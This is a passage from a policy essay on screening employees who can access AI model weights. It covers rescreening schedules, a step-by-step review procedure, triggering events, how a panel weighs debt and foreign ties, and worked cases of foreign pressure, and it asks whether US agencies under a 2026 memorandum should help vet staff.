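The rescreening intervals come from PS-3, a control in a US government security catalogue that lets each organisation choose its own. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, sets them at five, ten or 15 years for people with clearances, according to Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)*. The SL5 intervals are far shorter. On average, nine months would pass between an event and the next rescreening at SenL-1, and six and a half months at SenL-5, so the levels differ much more in the depth of the checks than in their frequency.

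Even the shortest interval can leave problems undetected for months. If the engineer with gambling debts were at SenL-5, her second rescreening would fall in March, two months after her first bet, and her credit file would still be clean. The third would come 13 months later, nine months after her first missed payment. A company that relied on the schedule alone would not learn of her debts until after a lender had sued her.

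The standard is a first draft, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can resist the most capable states. They call it "inherently limited" and say companies may need the government's help. A later version of the control, in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research. The task force's *Open Questions* does not settle how to screen non-US citizens to an equal standard, or whether the monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois. These are large gaps for an industry that recruits worldwide and has most of its headquarters in California.

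### The procedure, step by step

A developer could still use the framework's main ideas, with fewer levels and less paperwork. One workable version has 11 steps:

1. List everyone who can reach the weights. The list should come from actual permissions and include people who can grant themselves access, hold signing keys or approve other people's requests. Managers re-approve it every month.
2. Put each person in a tier that matches their access. A small company may need only two, one for people who can copy weights or change the controls and one for people who get direct access for a particular task. Staff who only send requests to a model stay outside the programme. Passing a review makes someone eligible for access but does not grant it, which RAND notes is also true of a government clearance.
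3. Explain the programme and collect the signatures the law requires. People should hear about it before they accept a job with weight access, while they can still easily choose another.
4. Review everyone on the list once a year. The review combines a search of records, the same few questions for everybody about outside approaches, outside jobs and serious debt, and a conversation. The UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021) calls the care of vetted staff "aftercare" and says it is more than filling in annual forms, because it includes welfare and support.
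5. Hold an earlier review if a listed event occurs.
6. Collect only facts that bear on the written criteria. If a debt comes from a hospital bill, the file should record that the debt has an innocent cause and leave out the illness.
7. Have a panel of three decide, with one member each from security, the personnel department and engineering. The engineer should understand the access but work outside the person's chain of command. A security officer can suspend access at once in an emergency, but the suspension lapses unless the panel confirms it within five working days.
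8. Choose the mildest response that deals with the risk.
9. Let the person appeal to somebody who took no part in the decision. Their pay continues in the meantime, though a suspension of access may have to stay in place.
10. Delete records the company no longer needs. California requires employers to keep personnel records for at least four years, so for some papers this will mean locking them away from the security office until the period ends.
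11. Review the person again when they leave.

The last step, handling departures, matters because people who leave take their knowledge with them and may be angry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend promptly ending a departing person's access, recovering devices, confirming that no company data remains in personal accounts and reminding the person of their continuing duties. The company should also check what the person copied over the previous few months, since anyone planning to take files would probably do it before resigning.

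### Events that prompt an earlier review

A written list of triggering events tells staff what to report and stops managers from ordering reviews of people they dislike. For staff with weight access, it could contain:

- a request from an outsider for non-public information, or an offer or threat connected with the person's work
- a pending charge or a conviction for fraud, theft, violence or computer crime
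- a debt more than 120 days overdue, or a court judgment for an unpaid debt
- a new job, investment or advisory role with a competitor or a foreign state
- a serious security violation, such as copying weights to an unapproved machine, or repeated smaller ones
- a move to a higher tier
- a resignation, or notice that the company is ending the person's job

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers report security violations whether or not anyone meant harm. A staff review should also include violations that seem accidental, because a spy may try to pass off a deliberate violation as carelessness.

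Divorce is not on the list. Some spies in Herbig's study had recently divorced, but most divorced people never betray an employer, and a manager can offer help without opening a security file. Complaints about safety and reports to a regulator must also stay off the list, or the programme would become a way to punish critics.

Kelly (2025), in *Control & Computer Security*, draws on his career as an FBI agent to argue against testing randomly chosen employees with fake approaches from foreign agents. He says investigators would normally need grounds to suspect the person first, partly because a sting may induce someone to do what they would never otherwise have done. His point about constitutional rights applies mainly to the government, but private companies have a practical reason to avoid stings, since staff who know about the tests may mistake a real approach for a drill and ignore it.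 Fake phishing emails are much less troubling because an employee who fails one normally just gets more training.

### How the panel weighs debt and foreign ties

Just Security suggests that developers adapt the federal guidelines on foreign influence and financial vulnerability for their most sensitive jobs. A private version could look like this:

| | Debt | Foreign influence |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it serious | The debt is growing, the person hid it, or they cannot explain where new money came from | Somebody has asked for information or a favour, or has power over the person's family, money or future |
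| What reduces the concern | An illness or divorce caused it, the person reported it early, or they have kept to a repayment plan for several months | The person reported the approach, refused it, and has no outside role that conflicts with their work |
| What the employer cannot verify | Loans from relatives or illegal lenders, and most accounts abroad | Who the caller really is, whether a threat is genuine, and whether contact has stopped |

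The size of a debt matters less than whether the employee has it under control. Someone who owes $80,000 and pays on time is under less pressure than someone who owes $15,000 to a lender she is afraid of. The company can ask to see a repayment plan and records of a few months' payments, but it has no way to find a second loan that the employee leaves out.

US arms-export rules offer a partial model for screening staff for foreign influence. Just Security describes a provision that lets companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their agents or nationals. Basing the test on conduct instead of nationality is sensible, but ordinary family contact should not count. A developer should narrow the test to requests, payments, conflicting jobs and pressure, and apply it to everyone.

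The panel also needs a rule for uncertain cases. Federal adjudicators resolve any remaining doubt against the employee, which suits a short pause in access but not a dismissal. A company could pause an employee's access when it has reasonable doubt about them, but find them at fault only if misconduct is more likely than not.

The panel can then choose among five outcomes:

| Outcome | When it fits | How it ends |
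|---|---|---|
| No action | The facts are wrong, minor or already resolved | The panel closes the file |
| Support | The person has a problem but nobody is exploiting it | The person decides when to stop |
| Narrower access | The person can work safely through an interface or with a second person present | The panel reviews it after 30 to 90 days |
| Suspension of access | The facts are unclear and could be serious | The panel must renew it or restore access by a fixed date |
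| Removal of access | The risk will last, or the person has seriously broken the rules | The person can reapply after a year if circumstances change |

Support can accompany any of the others. Dismissal is not in the table because the panel decides only about access.

### An official asks for a favour

Suppose an engineer loads model weights every week to fine-tune them. One Sunday his aunt calls from the country where he grew up to say that the police have arrested his brother. An hour later, a man phones and says he works for the interior ministry. He says that the brother's case could go smoothly and that he may soon need a favour from the engineer. On Monday morning the engineer tells the security office.

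On the first day, a security officer thanks the employee and writes down what he and the caller said. She asks him to keep the phone number and any messages, and not to negotiate alone. The caller may be an intelligence officer, a corrupt policeman or a fraudster who heard about the arrest, and the company cannot tell which. It should discuss with him how to involve the FBI, which handles counterintelligence inside the United States. He may fear that this will endanger his brother, and the company cannot promise him that it won't.

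The officer pauses his direct access that afternoon and records the pause as a precaution. His pay stays the same, and his colleagues hear only that he is helping another team. Because the information came from him rather than a purchased report, the company does not have to give the notices required by the law on background reports. It would do the same for a colleague threatened by a local criminal, so the decision does not depend on where his family lives.

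During the first week, the panel checks his recent file transfers and talks to him. It finds nothing unusual, and he says he has promised the caller nothing. The company gives him the name of a counsellor and offers to pay for a lawyer for his brother. The panel then lets him return to fine-tuning through an interface that cannot copy the weights. He also stops approving other people's requests for now, because an approver can help a thief without accessing any files himself.

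Narrowing the employee's access makes sense even though he has done nothing wrong and could reasonably object. His honesty does not end the pressure on him, and the next call may be worse. Narrower access also protects him, because he cannot be forced to hand over files he cannot reach.

The panel meets again after 30 days. If the calls have continued, it keeps the limits and starts looking for a permanent role that the engineer would like and that does not need direct access. If his brother is free and the calls have stopped, the panel will probably restore his access, but it should ask a few questions first, because the caller may have lost interest or may have got what he wanted. The engineer's account and the transfer logs are the best evidence the panel can get, but they cannot rule out that the engineer described something secret over the phone.

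### If he had hidden the call

If the engineer says nothing, the company will probably never find out. But at his next yearly review, somebody will ask whether a foreign government has put pressure on him or his family. The question gives him a second chance to tell the truth, and he can no longer keep the secret just by staying silent.

How the company should respond depends on what he did in the meantime:

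| What he did | Access | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the call the next morning | Narrower for at least 30 days | No change |
| Reported it three weeks later, having refused the favour | Suspended while the panel checks the logs, then narrower | No change |
| Said nothing, but admitted it when asked | Removed for about a year | Probably a warning |
| Denied it when asked, and evidence later showed he had lied | Removed | Possible dismissal |
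| Secretly passed on weights or security details | Removed at once | Dismissal, and a report to the FBI |

The second row is deliberately lenient. A frightened person may need time to decide whether to come forward, and if a delay of a few days meant losing his job, he would have no reason to do so after the first night.

A recruiter may also begin with a harmless request, such as for the names of people on a team, and later threaten to expose the engineer for answering. The company can weaken that threat by promising to treat a small disclosure leniently if the engineer reports it promptly, though it could not extend the promise to someone who had copied the weights.

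### Executives, founders and security staff

Executives are hard to review because the reviewers work for them. A chief executive without access to the weights can also do harm by telling an administrator to make an exception. The simplest remedy is to give executives no direct access, which few of them need, and no power to approve exceptions alone.

Executives would still have influence over other people, so they should go through the same yearly review. An outside reviewer should carry it out and report to independent members of the board. This may achieve little where a founder controls the board. In that case, the reviewer's contract could name someone else to inform, such as a major investor, and forbid the company from dismissing the reviewer during a case.

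The criteria need some adjustment for executives. An executive may meet foreign officials every month for good reasons, so a list of contacts would be less useful than a record of what those officials asked for and offered. The panel should also ask executives about loans against their shares. A founder who has borrowed $50 million this way may have a perfect credit record, yet a fall in the share price could leave him desperate for money from a foreign investor. If a problem arises, the board can suspend an executive's power to approve security exceptions without removing him from his job.

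The people who run the programme also hold sensitive positions, because they know which events raise an alarm and can read or alter their colleagues' files. Kelly recommends keeping an insider threat team somewhat independent of the security department, as companies do with audit committees. Someone outside the team should review its members, and the system should log every file they open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest compulsory holidays and job rotation for people with high privileges, because a stand-in may notice misuse. A company with only one or two such specialists would have to bring in a stand-in from outside.

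### Contractors and cloud providers

Thiergart and colleagues would assign Sensitivity Levels to outside developers as well as employees. This is practical for a contractor who works alongside staff for a year, because the company can put him on the list, ask him the same questions and end his access under the same rules, though his own employer would decide about his job.

A large cloud provider is unlikely to let a customer question its administrators. The developer could instead require the provider, by contract, to review them to a similar standard, report how many people could reach the weights, and withdraw a person's access when a serious concern arises. The provider would not need to name the person or give the reason.

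The developer also needs a way to check that the provider does this. Britain's assurance scheme for defence and security contractors assesses whether a firm's policies and procedures for looking after vetted staff meet the required standards. An independent auditor could assess cloud providers in the same way, and several AI developers could rely on one audit. If a provider refuses to be audited, the developer should encrypt the weights so that the provider's staff cannot read them, or keep its most valuable models elsewhere.

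### Whether losing access should cost pay or equity

Staff who lose access as a precaution should keep their full pay. The US Department of Energy follows this principle for people who work with nuclear weapons. An AI developer has an additional reason to adopt it, because shares can make up much of an engineer's income, and someone who could lose $1 million in unvested shares by reporting a threat has a strong reason to stay silent.

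People can also lose access through no fault of their own. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the company's foreign employees could not use the models until the controls were lifted later that month. Cutting their pay for losing access would have punished them for their nationality.

Permanent changes are harder. If an engineer moves to a less senior job because pressure on his family continues, the company could keep his salary the same for a year, let him keep all the shares it has already granted, and base later grants on the new job. This is generous, but such cases should be rare. Someone who lied or stole has a much weaker claim to this treatment, and the company should set out in the share agreement what happens to the shares in that case.

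A bonus for holding weight access would cause a similar problem, since people would hide their troubles to keep it. If a company wants to compensate staff for the intrusion, it could make a single payment when they join the programme.

### The reviewing work for 50 and for 500 people

No developer has published how much work such a programme takes. The following estimate uses invented but plausible figures. Each year, for every 100 people on the list:

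- Staff carry out 100 scheduled reviews, at two hours each.
- Ten triggering events need a first look, at five hours each. The government's record checks alone produce four or five new alerts, and self-reports and colleagues' reports would add more.
- Two of those events go to the panel, at 40 hours each for everybody involved.
- One panel decision every two years leads to an appeal, which takes 30 hours.
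- Twenty people join, leave or change tier, at three hours each.

Keeping the access list, training staff and updating the legal forms takes another 400 hours a year, whatever the size of the list. The total for *n* people is then 400 + 4.05*n* hours. With 1,600 working hours in a year, this gives:

| Assumptions | 50 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 600 hours (0.4 full-time staff) | 2,400 hours (1.5) |
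| Five times as many triggering events | 900 hours (0.6) | 5,300 hours (3.3) |
| Ten more hours per review, for interviews with the person and references | 1,100 hours (0.7) | 7,400 hours (4.6) |

A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could afford even the highest figure. Staff time spent answering questions would add a few hundred hours at most for the larger group, and routine reports of foreign holidays would add more. One serious investigation could also make the estimate too low, since 1,000 hours on a single suspected theft would more than double the smaller programme's annual hours.

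A group of 50 staff would send only about one case a year to the panel, so panel members would get little practice and might treat similar people differently. They could practice on invented cases, such as an engineer whose brother was arrested, and compare their decisions before a real case arrives. Small developers could also share an experienced outside panel member, provided that person does not pass one company's secrets to another.

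## Whether government should help vet AI company staff

Suppose an engineer's aunt calls to say that his brother has been arrested and an official wants a favour. If the engineer tells no one, his employer will find it hard to help him, because court records and credit files won't mention the official. An intelligence agency might know about the approach, perhaps because it reads the official's messages or has a source in the official's ministry. But a private company cannot search the agency's files, and the agency may stay silent because a warning that names the engineer could expose its source.

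In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026), who worked for the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, said that American companies "operate blind" before a theft. He said a technology company has no way to know if a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. In one of his cases, from 2011, the state-backed Chinese firm Sinovel recruited someone who already worked for its American supplier, American Superconductor, to hand over source code for wind turbines. The supplier lost more than $1 billion in market value and shrank from over 900 employees to fewer than 300. Lyons does not say that US agencies knew about the approach in time, so a government check might not have helped. The benefit of such checks is very hard to estimate because agencies keep secret how often they know of such approaches.

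### Five kinds of help

| Form of help | What the company would learn | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Threat briefings | Which methods, front companies and events foreign recruiters use | Officials willing to share or declassify details |
| Name checks | Yes or no: whether an agency has a concern about a particular person | An agreement with an agency, and preferably the employee's consent |
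| Voluntary clearances | Whether the government would trust the person with secrets, now and later | Usually classified work and US citizenship |
| Rap Back | New arrests, matched by fingerprint | A law that authorises it |
| A statutory vetting duty | Whatever the law makes companies check | An act of Congress |

Briefings intrude least, because no official has to judge an individual. If the government warned that a certain ministry was putting pressure on engineers' relatives, the company could ask all its privileged staff about such pressure. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) could give companies unclassified information on how states target their staff. The FBI could also warn the engineer directly and offer help. Lyons wants researchers under pressure from Beijing to be able to report it and receive protection instead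 of prosecution.

*AI Security Priorities* describes government background investigations that borrow parts of the clearance process, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Lying to government investigators can be a crime. A full clearance would also let the company receive classified warnings. In the paper, experts ranked government-supported checks tenth for cost-effectiveness among ways to improve AI security, but not in the top ten for importance.

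The draft SL5 standard is meant to resist operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues list classified contracts, information sharing and new legal powers as ways for government to help companies vet staff against such operations.

Rap Back would give companies better arrest records, but it would not show whether a foreign government had approached an employee. A statutory duty could cover both, and researchers could not avoid it by moving to an American competitor. Lyons proposes mandatory counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient. That would include many universities and small firms that hold nothing as valuable as model weights. *AI Security Priorities* cites Section 1627 of the 2026 defence authorisation act as an example of security rules for AI companies that work with the Pentagon. It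 notes open questions about which companies the president would designate, how officials would enforce the rules and how agencies would protect trade secrets.

### What the June memorandum commits the government to

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" "assisting with personnel vetting", as well as sharing threat intelligence and testing defences together.

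Government help with vetting is therefore optional for both sides. The memorandum does not define whom agencies would check, which files they would search or what they would tell the company. It applies only within existing law, so it does not override California's rules on background reports. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so an employee whom an agency wrongly flags could not sue under it.

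It is unclear whether any agency has begun to help with vetting. The lack of public announcements is weak evidence either way, because many details of a new government process for advanced AI were still confidential in August, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. In October the NSA referred to its "Super Intelligence Security Center". This may be a new name for the AI Security Center, through which the memorandum's partnerships were supposed to run.

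### Findings that the employee never sees

Lyons also asks Congress to let technology companies check employees for foreign influence and to override California's law on investigative reports, so that job candidates could not get a copy of the findings. The override makes sense because a foreign service could otherwise have an agent apply for a job, request the report and learn what American investigators knew.

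But Lyons overstates the problem when he says the California law in effect prevents these assessments. The law allows a company to order a report on foreign ties if the company follows the rules on disclosure and consent, and it relaxes those rules for suspected misconduct. The conflict mainly concerns routine reports on people who are not under suspicion. Just Security proposes a narrower override that would lift only the procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs.

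Just Security also suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company a recommendation about access. This might make an override unnecessary, since California's law covers reports from agencies that sell or supply them to employers, and an intelligence service is probably not such an agency. However, neither the employee nor the company could then check the finding.

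The effect of that secrecy depends on how accurate the checks are. As an invented example, suppose AI companies submit 1,000 names, including two people recruited by foreign services. From its files, the agency correctly flags 30% of recruited people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it would flag 0.6 recruited people and about ten others, so about 6% of those flagged would be real cases. The company would learn little from a clean result, which would lower the chance that someone is a recruit only from 0.2% to 0.14%.

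With ordinary record checks, the company can improve such odds by asking the employee for an explanation, but here it would not know what to ask. The agency might have confused the engineer with somebody else, which happens easily with Chinese names because many different names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. He could quickly clear up the mistake if he knew about it.

People who lose a government clearance normally get a statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing. An engineer who loses access to model weights on a secret recommendation might get neither. Lyons and Just Security do not propose an appeal, and *AI Security Priorities* does not mention one in its discussion of vetting. Under these proposals, an American engineer would have less chance to contest the government's evidence than the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had. Lyons complains that Xiaomi overturned a Pentagon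 designation in court because the Pentagon could not produce enough unclassified evidence.

In some British court cases that involve secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and argues for the person it is used against, but generally cannot discuss it with them afterwards. A similar advocate for engineers could catch a flag based on mistaken identity or an old, harmless contact. Until engineers have similar protection, a company should treat a secret flag as grounds for narrower access at full pay, never for dismissal.

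Two of Lyons's other proposals would produce evidence that an employee could see. One is a public register of organisations in the United States supported by hostile states, which would also record key employees' membership of foreign recruitment programmes. The other is a list of organisations involved in economic espionage, and everyone would be barred from knowingly accepting money from them. Neither would identify a spy whose paymaster is not listed, but an employee could dispute a public entry.

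### When the vetting agency has a dispute with the company

The memorandum that offers help also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the targets as companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* interprets the memorandum as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic, although the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos model.

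The secretary of war is supposed to develop the partnerships and also has to cut off companies that break the memorandum's policies. An official who wanted to pressure a company could delay its checks or raise doubts about a researcher it cannot easily replace. If the evidence were secret, the company could not tell a real warning from a political one. No public evidence suggests that any official has done this to an AI company.

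The company would formally keep the final decision, but that offers limited protection because a developer that depends on federal contracts would hesitate to leave someone in a sensitive job after the government had advised against it.

*AI Security Priorities* comes closest to answering this concern. It recommends independent audits of security partnerships in general, possibly by a joint board of government and industry, and warns that partnerships without clear lines of authority are politically vulnerable. Such a board might notice if an agency started flagging more of a company's staff after a dispute, but it would not help an individual engineer unless it could also reopen the engineer's case. Giving the checks to an agency that does not buy AI would remove one obvious conflict of interest.

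### What happens to foreign researchers

The US government generally grants security clearances only to citizens, so a company that required one for access to model weights would exclude many of its researchers, however trustworthy they were. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are US citizens, so fewer than 70% would have trouble getting a clearance.

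Just Security's answer is that careful vetting would let foreign staff keep working. Administration officials had considered barring them from the most advanced models, and the export controls on two Anthropic models in June did shut out the company's own foreign employees until the end of the month. Instead, Just Security would scale the checks to a person's access:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists.
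- People who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move weights or disable safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

This is a good reply to the claim that vetting must exclude foreigners, but it is less convincing about whether foreign staff would want to stay. In the survey of scientists of Chinese descent, many planned to avoid federal grants because they feared legal trouble over a form. A secret check could worry people more. *AI Security Priorities* also warns that excessive vetting can slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people. Lyons calls foreign talent one of America's most decisive advantages and says that laws should target the Chinese party-state, not Chinese people. But any check for foreign influence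 will still fall mainly on people with family or colleagues abroad.

### Joining the federal queue

Federal vetting already has a backlog of about 121,000 cases. If five AI developers each sent 500 people for full investigations, the extra 2,500 cases would increase it by only about 2%. But those 2,500 people would also have to wait, and a researcher who cannot start work for months may accept another offer.

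The government replies that technology will shorten the wait. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who described using AI to make many small decisions and then bring the results to a human. That may speed up the routine parts of an investigation, but it will do less for the hard cases, where investigators need to interview people or the employee asks for a hearing.

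Government expertise may also be scarce. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had no visible part in the government's latest AI security project. *AI Security Priorities* lists that agency as one of the partners that vetting would need.

A name check could be faster than a clearance because it does not require a full investigation. Companies should still complete their own reviews first and grant access based on the results. Otherwise they would have to wait for a slow federal office before starting their research.

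### Clearances for a field of research

The most far-reaching proposal would require government clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. Reuters reported on 6 December 2026 that the NSA was considering this requirement. The NSA might also demand a first look at any significant code-breaking results, according to the Reuters report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency had shared its proposals with AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal rules.

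Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Reuters's sources. The government has a serious reason for concern. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman accepted that the government should decide who sees such work and when. But he called encryption "a little bit of special case", so his argument does not extend to AI research in general.

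One of Reuters's sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian objected that foreign companies would do the research themselves: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts argue the controls would harm national security.

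Soghoian's objection has less force against vetting people who can copy model weights, because a foreign company cannot rediscover a particular set of weights as a foreign mathematician can rediscover a theorem. It has to steal them or train its own model. Unlike a clearance requirement for cryptography, one for weight access also leaves uncleared researchers free to study the subject.

A system built for the first purpose could be misused for the second. Once companies routinely send names to an agency and act on its answers, officials could extend the checks from people who hold weights to people who work on a topic the officials find inconvenient. The June memorandum doesn't limit which jobs the vetting help may cover. Congress could limit the checks to staff who can copy or alter weights, and could make the power expire after a few years unless Congress votes to renew it.
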